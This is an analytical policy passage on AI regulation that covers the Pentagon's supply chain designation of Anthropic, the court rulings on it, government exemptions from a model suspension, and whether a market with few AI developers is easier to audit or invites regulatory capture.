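A government that relies on a model has its own reasons to keep it running. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, Claude was the only model in use on the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon allowed six months to replace it, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). In mid-March the military was still using Claude in operations in Iran, and an official expected to need more than a month to start the transition (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Eight months after the designation, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. A safety regulator who wanted Claude suspended overnight would have had to argue with a military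 that still depended on it.

A government can also punish a supplier for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government's supply chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the government's risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could have corrected if asked (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).

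A month later, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority pointed to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude and held that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives. The ruling concerns defence purchasing and doesn't stop Anthropic from selling Claude to anyone else. But under this ruling, a developer could lose its military contracts because of a safeguard that an auditor would approve of.

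The June export order came while this dispute was still in court. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The administration says it issued the order because Anthropic didn't take Amazon's warning seriously. No public evidence proves that the contract dispute influenced the order, but the government gave so few reasons at the time that outsiders couldn't rule it out.

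The list of approved users creates another conflict. Government agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Officials who can exempt their own departments from a suspension won't feel much of the disruption it causes. An independent regulator should draw up the list from published criteria, such as danger to patients, and the departments that buy AI should apply like everyone else.

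### Whether a few large developers are easier to oversee

Some researchers see an advantage in concentration. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can use computing power to govern AI partly because so few companies supply advanced chips. A regulator can identify all of these companies, and they can afford the scrutiny. A thorough audit at $5 million a year would cost 0.01% of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, saying it is efficient to reserve the demanding adequacy assessment for the largest developers.

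The best statistical evidence for this side comes from banking. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine studied 69 countries between 1980 and 1997, and found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets, but that countries that restricted competition tended to have more fragile banking systems. Their results don't show that supervision caused the greater stability, and their data end a decade before the 2008 crisis.

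Critics reply that large companies have too much influence over their supervisors. In a 2023 report, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, treated concentrated corporate power as the central problem of AI policy. The German journalist Tomas Rudl complains in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* (2026) that technology companies set the terms of the debate about AI's dangers. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how the industry influences regulation, and 15 named agenda-setting. The experts mostly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none.

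Both the influence and the knowledge gap were visible in 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a republished Axios report, describes executives planning for a disaster and trying to shape the laws that would follow it. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Such a scale is useful, and governments had nothing comparable. But these companies are writing a scale that may come to determine when a government thinks it should act against them.

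#### Audits as a barrier to smaller companies

Some people in the industry suspect that large developers want strict rules to burden their competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of this in 2023. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of the same thing in 2025.

Regulation has had this effect elsewhere. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose 17%, though most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year. Peter Iliev studied a law more closely related to audits, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and found that its rules on checking internal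 controls reduced the market value of small listed companies.

The AI audit laws do much more to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act would audit only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. For a developer at that threshold, a $1 million audit each year would add 0.3% to its spending. Large developers don't all welcome audits either. The Washington Examiner reported industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the bill.

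Audit fees are therefore a weak barrier for small developers. Hospitals and banks could create a stronger one by demanding an audit certificate from every supplier, including those the law exempts. Large developers could also create one by writing a standard that only developers with large safety departments could meet. Governments could reduce both dangers by offering small developers a cheaper audit and giving them a say in the standards.

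Having few developers makes it easier to decide whom to audit, but customers then have fewer alternatives when one fails, and fewer competitors are able to find a fault. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models, and its researchers had the skill to test Fable 5. If Amazon had owned Anthropic outright, the government might never have heard about the bypass.
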